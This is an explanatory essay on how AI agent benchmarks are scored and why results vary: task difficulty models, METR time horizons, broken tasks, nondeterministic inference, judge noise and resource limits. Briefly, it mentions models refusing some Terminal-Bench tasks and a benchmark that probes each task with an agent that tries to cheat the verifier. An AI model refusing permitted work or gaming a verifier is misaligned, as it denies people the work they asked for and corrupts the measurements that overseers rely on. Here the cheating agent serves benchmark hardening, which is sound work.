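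*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, fitted the model to 250 tasks that every agent attempted four times. Because the agents made equal numbers of attempts, ranking them by ability gives the same order as ranking them by success rate, but the model also places the tasks on the same scale as the agents. On the task of median difficulty, it predicts success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for three tiers of agents. It places 66 tasks (95% interval: 48 to 78) above the strongest agent's ability, so that agent should solve each of them less than half the time. By the formula, the top and bottom tiers are about 1.5 units apart. On a task three units harder than the median one, they would succeed about 14% and 3.5% of the time, so the gap between them would shrink from 35 points to 11.

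Difficulty is hard to estimate with this model for cases at the extremes. If every agent fails every run of a case, raising its estimated difficulty always improves the fit, so no finite estimate is best. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming in advance that difficulties follow a bell curve. *Messier* (2026), which combines results from many agent benchmarks, uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each unsolved case then gets a finite difficulty that depends partly on this assumption.

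The statistical model also assumes that the same cases are hard for all agents. In Multi-step SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of nine models at optimization but solved almost none of the version upgrades, and a single ability number can't represent both results. Adding a parameter for how sharply each case separates strong agents from weak ones doesn't solve this. In Messier, the rankings of the models with and without this parameter were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

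### METR's time horizons

METR describes difficulty by human time. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Agents then make six runs at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. With t for the human time, the curve is:

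ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β · log₂ t

This is the Rasch model with the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty. The number α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon, 2^(α/β), is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. Its predicted success rate is 77% on 30-minute tasks, 65% on one-hour tasks, 35% on four-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

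GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works, since agents usually take much less time than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Human time predicted its average success on these tasks but not which ones it could do.

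Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That would have been true of about 60% of the sets if the chance of success depended only on how long a task takes a human.

Nguyen and Fithian also dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The flexible curve they fitted instead predicted results on new groups of tasks better on all 12 of their measures. Human time was a good guide to difficulty over the whole range, but the curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They warn that the curve could be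 flat or steep again for tasks longer than those in the data, which went up to about 30 hours.

### When the hard tasks run out

A horizon is easiest to estimate when there are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than it. This was true for the first models METR measured, but later models have horizons in a range with few tasks. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of around 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A year later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks, and adds that METR more often had to guess how long those tasks take humans.

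*How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models, so solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and different software to run them. According to *METR have released time horizons 1.1*, this raised the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes and cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. Since May, it has marked all estimates above 16 hours on this task set as unreliable.

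The hardest tasks can also change estimates for much easier ones. Suppose the agent with the two-hour horizon improves only on the longest tasks. The curve has two parameters, so it can't rise at one end and stay the same at the other. It becomes flatter, perhaps with a horizon of 2.5 hours and a β of 0.45. The 80% horizon then falls from 24 minutes to 18, although the agent is no worse at short tasks. METR (2026) lists this among the limitations of its method and suggests a more flexible curve.

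METR published new estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The task set now includes much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), Faisal relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

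The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But if all the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, because counting only successful attempts underestimates how long hard tasks take.

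### Measuring progress on a task that nobody finishes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack skills. One range represents a company's network and has 32 steps, and the other represents an industrial control system and has 7.

With a budget of 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run reached 22, so all seven models had a success rate of zero on this range. Only the step counts showed the progress made over those 18 months. They also showed that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

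Opus's average of 9.8 steps out of 32 doesn't mean that it was 31% of the way to finishing, because the later steps may be harder and an agent that gets stuck never reaches them. Models soon completed the whole range. Tokenfeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that the range takes an expert about 20 hours and that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. A later version finished it in six of ten, and also completed the industrial range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

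### How reliably agents solve hard tasks

An agent's success rate on hard tasks could come from a few tasks it always solves or from many it occasionally solves. Li and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro in the Claude Code harness three times on all of ORAgentBench. To pass a task, a plan had to obey every hard constraint and score above 0.4 for quality, on a scale where matching the reference solution earns 0.5.

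| Level | Tasks | Average success rate | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 39.6% | 18 | 7 |
| Medium | 41 | 28.5% | 18 | 6 |
| Hard | 34 | 13.7% | 11 | 1 |

The agent solved nearly a third of the hard tasks at least once, but only one of them every time. Its average on the hard tasks equals 14 successful runs out of 102. Three of these were on the task it always solved, so the other 11 must have come from ten tasks, with nine solved once and one solved twice.

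This is close to what would happen if all 34 hard tasks were equally difficult. With a 13.7% chance on each, the agent would, on average, solve about 12 of them at least once in three runs, and probably none every time. The easy tasks don't fit this pattern. If the agent had a 39.6% chance on each, it would, on average, solve 25 at least once and two every time, but it actually solved 18 at least once and seven every time. The "easy" group therefore included both tasks that the agent could do reliably and tasks that were probably beyond it. The agent never solved 14 of the 32, so the label described almost half the group poorly.

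### Hard, broken or out of time

An agent that fails every run of a task may lack the ability, but the task could also be impossible. The Rasch model would assign a very high difficulty to Dong and colleagues' request for the battery level of a machine without a battery. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that a fitted difficulty can include how feasible a task is and how strict its verifier is. A good fit doesn't rule this out. Given a successful and a failed result from the data it was fitted to, the paper's model assigned the successful one a higher probability of success 93.7% of the time, but correctly predicting that every agent fails a broken task would also count toward that figure.

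The best evidence that a task is possible is a solution that passes the verifier. Li and colleagues had an agent solve every draft task using only the files that a tested agent would see, and revised the task until it had a valid reference solution. Human reviewers then checked it. Terminal-Bench 3.0, a benchmark of 74 tasks that agents do through a computer's command line, tests each proposed task with a leading agent, an agent that applies the known solution, and an agent that tries to cheat. For tasks already in use, the Rasch model can help by showing which results are surprising. If weak agents solve a task that strong ones fail, the verifier and the instructions are worth checking.

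A task can also look harder than it is because the agent runs out of time or tokens. Until recently, a larger budget rarely changed the results of security tests, because agents stopped making progress anyway. AISI found that this changed around November 2025 and that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. The measured difficulty of a long task therefore depends partly on the limit the testers chose.

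Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, tried to fix all these problems. Its makers gave agents eight hours for every task, after which the leading models hardly ever ran out of time. They repaired the instructions, environments or verifiers of 19 tasks and removed eight others:

- two that all the latest models solved in five out of five runs;
- two that models refused to do;
- two whose solutions were publicly available;
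- two with unresolved problems of quality or compatibility.

They didn't remove any task for being too hard, and they are looking for more difficult ones. They remove a task as too easy only if all 40 runs succeed. If eight models each had a 95% chance of solving a task in any run, there would be only a 13% chance of all 40 runs succeeding, so the task would probably stay in.

Removing even a few tasks changes the score. The best agent on Terminal-Bench 3.0 solved 34.4% of 74 tasks, but its score would drop to 32.6% if the two tasks that every agent solves were removed and nothing else changed. The benchmark's makers therefore use version numbers to show which results are still comparable. A change in the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means agents have to run again. A change in the second means the saved runs can be regraded with a corrected verifier, and a change in the third means the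 old results still count.

### Dropping, keeping or separating extreme cases

Broken tasks should be repaired or dropped, because they measure nothing about the agent. They distort results most when a benchmark is used to measure high reliability. If 2% of the tasks are impossible, no agent can score 99%, which is one reason METR gives for not publishing a 99% time horizon.

The main argument for dropping tasks that every agent solves is that they take computing time and compress the scores into a narrow range near the top. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%. On the harder tasks of version 3.0, they scored 33.8% and 21.1%, so the gap grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. Grok 4.5 scored slightly higher than Opus on version 2.1 (79.3%) but lower on version 3.0 (17.8%). Easy tasks can still reveal that a new version of an agent has lost an ability, so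 developers have reason to keep running them internally.

Tasks that no agent solves are valuable if someone has shown that they can be completed, because the next models will be measured on them. They don't help compare today's success rates, and removing them can make agents look much better. Without the 38 tasks that no model solved, every success rate in Multi-step SWE would more than double. On AISI's 32-step range, agents went from no completions to six in ten within months. METR's estimates became unreliable because it had too few tasks that the best models failed.

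*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) reports that keeping only the most informative tasks tends to select tasks that are too hard and too similar to each other, which makes it harder to estimate the score on the full benchmark. Its method first divides the tasks by difficulty and then picks informative ones from every level.

Reporting each difficulty level separately, as ORAgentBench does with its easy, medium and hard tasks, avoids most of these problems. A low score on hard tasks then can't hide progress on the others, and readers can ignore a level on which all agents score zero or 100%. But each level has fewer tasks than the whole benchmark, so its score is noisier. One task changes the overall ORAgentBench score by less than a percentage point, but the hard-level score by almost three.

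Difficulty levels should be set independently of the results of the agents being compared. If a developer excludes a task as "too hard" after its own agent has failed it, that agent's score rises and a competitor's may fall. Levels based on how long humans take, expert ratings or the results of earlier agents avoid this problem if the designers fix them before the first run.

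## Why identical runs give different results

Every run of a deployed model uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the weights can't cause run-to-run noise. When an agent's score changes on a second run, people often attribute the change to "random initialisation". In machine learning, this phrase usually refers to the random values that weights have before training, which help explain why separately trained copies of a model differ. People also use it loosely for anything that varies at the start of a run, such as the seed of a random number generator.

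*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten copies of each of five small language models. The copies were trained on the same text, but with different initial weights and with the text in a different order. Copies of the same size generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two copies of the largest model whose training had been unstable. But equally accurate copies often chose different answers to the same question. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means that two copies agree no more often than chance and 1 means that they always agree.

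Retraining a model with the same recipe but a new seed can change its score, which matters when researchers compare training methods. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that this produced about twice as much variation as the sampling error from testing on only 1,000 questions. Retraining can't explain why two runs of the same released model differ, because the model's weights are the same in both.

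### Sampling, temperature and seeds

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. With zᵢ for the score of token i and T for a setting called the temperature:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …]

A lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

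| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of 0, so the software simply takes the highest-scoring token.

The random picks come from a program that calculates a random-looking sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Two runs with different seeds soon produce different text, even if they nearly always pick the same next token. If they have a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, they have a 37% chance of still being identical after 100 tokens and about a 1 in 23,000 chance after 1,000.

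In theory, a developer could make runs identical by fixing the seed or setting the temperature to 0, as long as everything else stayed the same.

### Ten full runs of each agent

Bjarnason and colleagues tested how much agents' scores vary between runs and whether a temperature of 0 makes them stable. They combined three models with two harnesses, R2E-Gym and their own nano-agent, to make six agents. Each agent attempted all 500 issues of SWE-Bench-Verified ten times at the temperature recommended for its model and ten times at temperature 0, producing 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls.

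In the table, the spread is the difference in percentage points between the best and worst of the ten full runs, and SD is the standard deviation.

| Model and harness | Average, usual temperature | SD | Spread | Average, temperature 0 | SD | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 2.2 | 16.4% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 5.0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 5.4 |
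| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 3.6 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 5.4 | 19.2% | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 3.2 | 63.8% | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 4.8 | 35.4% | 1.7 | 5.8 |

A single full run of Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0 could have scored anywhere from 60.6% to 66.6%, so an improvement of two or three points between two single runs could easily be noise.

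At temperature 0, the standard deviation was higher for four of the six agents and the same for the other two, so there is no sign that temperature 0 removes the noise. This doesn't prove that it adds noise, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the true value is 1.5, estimates of 1.1 and 1.9 would both be unsurprising.

Setting the temperature to 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's average by 11 points in nano-agent and by 15 in R2E-Gym, so a developer who chose that setting to get stable results would have tested a much weaker agent. The other two models' averages changed by less than two points.

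### How one token can change a run

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of trajectories to find the first token that differed, counting from the end of the shared prompt. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of that token was 5 at the usual temperature and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were 9 and 32. Temperature 0 delayed the split but didn't prevent it, and runs typically split within the first 1% of the trajectory.

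After the split, the model is continuing two different texts, so its later probabilities differ too. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, loops over the pages of a long list. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run correctly guessed which file it needed and searched only there, but it put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the issue.

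This pair of runs shows how a small difference can grow, but it can't prove that the phrase at token 94 determined the outcome, because the runs could have diverged again at any later point. Restarting the agent many times from each phrase would show how much the choice of phrase changed the agent's chance of success.

Most early splits don't change the result. In a set of five attempts at its usual temperature, Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved, on average, 49% of the issues every time and failed 24% every time. All the noise in its score came from the remaining 27%, which it solved in some attempts but not others. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because small differences have more time to grow, but they didn't compare tasks of different lengths. Both harnesses kept the whole history in the context, so the study doesn't show how compaction affects the noise.

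### Arithmetic that depends on other users

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output because the token scores themselves can change slightly between requests. Computers store most of these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

- (1,230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,234 again, so the result is 1,230.
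- 1,230 + (4 + 4): the sum in brackets is 8. Adding it to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

In floating-point arithmetic, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) because each grouping rounds different intermediate results. Each rounding error in a real model is small, but the model does an enormous number of additions.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains that the order changes mainly because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The rounding in one user's request therefore depends on how busy the server is. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result every time, which is evidence against the common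 theory that the order changes because the GPU's many cores finish their work unpredictably.

The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks highest when two scores are almost equal. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

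A fixed seed doesn't guarantee identical runs at temperatures above 0, because the same random number can select a different token if the probabilities have shifted. Users of a hosted model usually can't prevent these shifts. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) lists batching, the distribution of requests over several machines and the provider's choice of numerical precision as causes of variation even with temperature 0 and a seed. Its tests of three hosted models on database tasks, with three full runs each, gave standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.2 points.

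### What batch-invariant computation costs

Batch-invariant kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's texts were identical. These kernels are slower because the fastest way to divide up a sum depends on the batch. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

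Making output repeatable can reduce throughput more on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding a single request that required repeatable output cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74%.

Newer methods are much faster. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation comes from software that switches between kernels as the batch changes. Its system fixes only the values that control this choice, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

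Other conditions besides batch size also have to stay the same. *Vosti* (2026) tested those two modes while varying how the server split up prompts and reused earlier calculations, and both modes still produced mismatches. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the number or type of GPUs can also change a model's output at temperature 0, especially for models that write long chains of reasoning.

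Repeatable output helps developers find bugs, but it doesn't make a single score more representative. If a server could reproduce Devstral-2's 60.6% run exactly, the agent would get 60.6% every time, even though it averaged 63.8% over ten ordinary runs.

### Tools, websites and real devices

Much of the text in an agent's context comes from its tools, and this text can change even when the model's arithmetic stays the same. A test program may print how long it took, a search engine may return its results in a new order, and a shop may change its prices. Any such change can affect what the model does next. A benchmark can remove many of these differences by hosting its own websites and restoring them before each task, as WebArena-Pro does. Timing can still vary, and if a page loads slowly, the agent may look at it before it is complete.

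Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026), in *ARIA*, measured repeatability on a physical device, a car's infotainment system. Their software uses several model-based agents to try out a function, such as switching on Bluetooth, and report whether it works. They ran six test cases five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test case | Correct | Wrong verdict | Stopped with an error | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
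| Status bar | 5 | 0 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Bluetooth | 5 | 0 | 0 | 26.2 |
| System settings | 4 | 0 | 1 | 40.6 |
| Search for the seats app | 4 | 0 | 1 | 41.6 |
| Language selection (has a real defect) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.6 |
| Wi-Fi access point | 1 | 2 | 2 | 79.6 |

Four of the six unsuccessful runs stopped because they reached a limit on retries or steps. Such limits can turn a small difference, like one extra wrong click, into a failure.

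Azevedo and colleagues conclude that longer cases are less stable. The Wi-Fi case fits this, but the software got the second-longest case right every time. The software tended to report defects, which may have made that case easier to get right consistently. In the main experiment, it wrongly reported a defect in 8 of the 23 working functions it gave a verdict on. Azevedo and colleagues also say that runs that reached a verdict never disagreed, but in the Wi-Fi case one run reached the correct verdict and two reached the wrong one.

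### Simulated users

When a second language model plays the user, it adds its own noise. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) tested whether using the same seeds for two versions of an agent would make their conversations comparable. Although the simulated user ran at temperature 0 and every conversation began with a fixed greeting, the user's first message differed in 59% of the pairs that shared a seed. Within a task, success was barely correlated between the two conversations in a pair (−0.09 to 0.07). The correlation was no higher when the first messages were identical (0.04), so sharing seeds didn't cancel the noise.

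The same experiments show how noise can look like progress. On tasks the researchers had selected because the agent failed them, the success rate was 46.4% in the original runs and 50.8% when the agent simply tried again. On tasks the agent had always solved, the rate fell from 100% to 92.9%. A developer who changes an agent and then reruns only the tasks it failed will tend to see an improvement even if the change did nothing.

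A simulated user can also make a mistake that spoils the task, such as leaving out a detail the agent needs. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in a benchmark from Apple, whose 258 tasks have the agent read images from a simulated user and then act through a set of 511 tools. A model that checked the simulated user's behaviour flagged failures in 30 of the conversations with Claude 4.5 Opus and 72 of those with GLM 4.6V. These counts are rough, because in 100 conversations that a person also labelled, the checker caught only four of the ten real failures and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 90 conversations.

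Leaving out the flagged conversations hardly changed the order of the models, but it separated two that had tied. GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 both had a success rate of 41.5% on all tasks. Without the flagged conversations, GPT-5.4's rate was 45.8% and Kimi 2.6's was 41.3%. This doesn't necessarily mean GPT-5.4 was better, because the tasks left out were different for each model.

### Judge noise

A model judge may give a different verdict when it reads the same trajectory again. Ma, Feng and colleagues measured this separately from the noise in the agents' runs. They first repeated the whole benchmark three times with a fresh agent, user and environment. They then took one set of finished trajectories and had Claude 4.5 Sonnet judge it three times. The standard deviations, in percentage points, were:

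| Agent's model | Three new full runs | Three judgments of the same trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Kimi's score ranged from 40.4% to 41.9% when only the judging was repeated. Each run needs its own judgment, so the first column includes judge noise and should have the larger numbers. For Kimi it has the smaller one, because three repetitions are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the measured standard deviation to six times it. These results show that judge noise can be about as large as agent noise, but not which is larger.

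In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), generating new answers caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variation as judging the same answers again. The benchmark uses a panel of three judges, which reduces the variation from judging because their random errors partly cancel out.

Replacing the judge can change scores much more than rerunning the same judge. On the same trajectories, Claude 4.5 Opus had a success rate of 48.8% with Sonnet as the judge, 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5% with Qwen 3.5. Averaging many judgments by Sonnet wouldn't close these gaps, because Sonnet is consistently stricter. The gap also depended on the agent. On average, the Qwen judge scored agents built on Qwen models 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, and other agents 1.3 points higher.

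### Machine resources and time limits

The computer an agent works on can change its score in the same consistent way. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) began with a mismatch between Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of the benchmark's tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

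Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated this as a hard limit and shut down a task's software environment if it went over, even for a moment. The leaderboard's provider allowed temporary overruns. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness with six resource settings, from strict limits to none. Three of them show the pattern:

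| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but barely affected the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points, so the agent must have been solving tasks it couldn't solve before. It could now install large packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory.

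One task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages, which under strict memory limits uses up all the memory before they have written any code. Others avoid this problem by writing the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools. Strict limits therefore favour agents that use few resources, while generous ones favour agents that make good use of large tools. Both abilities are reasonable to test, but results obtained under different limits don't measure the same one.

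The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the success rate by 1.54 percentage points.

Time limits can have a similar effect, since a slow connection to the model leaves the agent less time to work. Anthropic noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, though it hasn't measured this formally. This is probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy.

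### Why repetition doesn't remove a shift

Random noise averages out over many runs, but a difference in resources pushes every run in the same direction. Suppose a developer wants to know how an agent would score without resource limits, but tests it with strict ones. Let b be the shift this causes, σ the standard deviation between full runs, and m the number of full runs. If the noise is independent from run to run, the average squared error of the mean score is:

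b² + σ²/m

Averaging more runs reduces random variation but not a shift that affects every run. The typical error is the square root of the squared shift plus the run-to-run variance divided by the number of runs. With a shift of 6 points and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it is 6.2 points after one run and still 6.0 after ten. Without the shift, ten runs would reduce it from 1.5 points to about 0.5. When there is a large shift, more runs therefore make the result look more precise but leave it almost as far from the value the developer wanted to measure.

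Testing two agents on the same machines removes the shift from the comparison only if the shift affects both equally. It might not, since strict limits in the Bayesian network task hurt only the agents that install large packages. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the agents ran with documented and matching resources.

Benchmark designers can reduce the problem by specifying both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the task stops. Anthropic recommends choosing two values at which scores differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, an upper limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition and prevented nearly two-thirds of the infrastructure errors. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has new limits on time, processors and memory, set using Anthropic's method.

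Changing when agents run can turn some shifts into ordinary noise, which more runs will help average out. If a developer runs one agent in the morning and another in the evening, a slower service in the evening will count against the second agent in every run. If both agents run at many different times on several days, slowdowns will affect them about equally.

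## How many runs a comparison needs

Each additional full run costs as much as the last. To decide how many are worth paying for, a researcher needs to know how much an agent's score varies from one full run to the next and the smallest difference between agents that matters.

### The noise in one full run

Suppose an agent has a fixed chance pᵢ of solving case i. The result of one run is 1 or 0, and its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The score of a full run is the sum of the N results divided by N. If the results are independent, their variances add up, and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N²:

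variance of the score = [p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)] / N² = (average of p(1 − p)) / N

The average of p is pass@1. The average of p² is pass^2, because two independent runs both succeed with probability p². So:

variance of the score = (pass@1 − pass^2) / N

In the worked example, pass@1 is 50%, pass^2 is 33.3% and there are five cases. The variance is 0.033, so the standard deviation is 18.3 percentage points. The four actual scores (80%, 40%, 40% and 40%) have a standard deviation of 20 points.

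Subtracting each case's pass^2 from its success rate gives an unbiased estimate of its p(1 − p), which shows where the noise comes from:

| Case | Successful runs | Estimate of p(1 − p) | Share of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 3 of 4 | 1/4 | 30% |
| C | 2 of 4 | 1/3 | 40% |
| D | 1 of 4 | 1/4 | 30% |
| E | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0% |

Cases A and E contribute nothing here, but four runs are too few to show that they never would. An agent with a 90% chance of solving case A would still solve it in all four runs about two-thirds of the time.

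Published scores fit the formula. If an agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each of the 500 issues in SWE-Bench-Verified, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in the R2E-Gym harness, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. The noise was lower because the agent nearly always solved some issues and almost never solved others. The gap is wider for Devstral-2 in nano-agent, where the same assumption predicts 2.2 points and the measured value was 1.1. Over five attempts, that agent solved 27% of the issues at least once but not every time. If it had an even chance on each of these and its other results never changed, the standard deviation would be 1.2 points.

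Two full runs give an estimate of the score's run-to-run variance. They disagree about a case with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of passing it, so the estimated variance is the share of cases on which they disagree, divided by 2N, where N is the number of cases. If two runs on 500 cases disagree on 100 of them, the standard deviation of the score is about 1.4 points.

The formula assumes that results within a full run are independent. A slow server could lower many of them at once, and adding cases doesn't reduce a shift like this. A shared shift with a standard deviation of 1 point would raise the noise from 1.5 points to 1.8. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) looked for such shifts. It tested ten reasoning methods and 12 models on six sets of questions, with 30 runs of each combination. Differences between whole runs explained 1.2% of the variance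 in results on single questions when the method varied, and 0.6% when the model varied. Part of that will be chance, and most of the tasks were reasoning problems rather than agent work.

### A few unstable cases

*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents correctly reuse things that tools give them, such as a download link that soon expires or a token they must copy exactly. It has 33 tasks, and most models attempted each one three times, at temperature 0 and with a simulated clock. Every run had the same result in 86.6% of 733 combinations of model and task.

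In Wang and colleagues' results, eight of the 33 tasks account for about 44% of the run-to-run variance. Those eight tasks had 43 of the roughly 98 task-model combinations in which some runs succeeded and others failed. The other 25 tasks had about 55, an average of two models each, although the paper describes them as essentially deterministic and attributes most of the variance to the eight. Counting these combinations is a fair way to measure variance here because, with three runs, one success and two successes give the same estimate of p(1 − p), 1/3, where p is the probability of success.

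We can use the same estimate to judge how reliable the ranking is. With 13.4% of combinations mixed, the average p(1 − p) is 0.045, so the score from one full run has a standard deviation of 3.7 points, and the average of three runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 77.8% and GPT-5.2 second with 74.7%. If both models are about as noisy as the average one, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3 points, which is about as large as the lead.

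Three failures in a row also count as a repeatable result, so a benchmark that is far too hard for an agent will appear to have almost no run-to-run noise.

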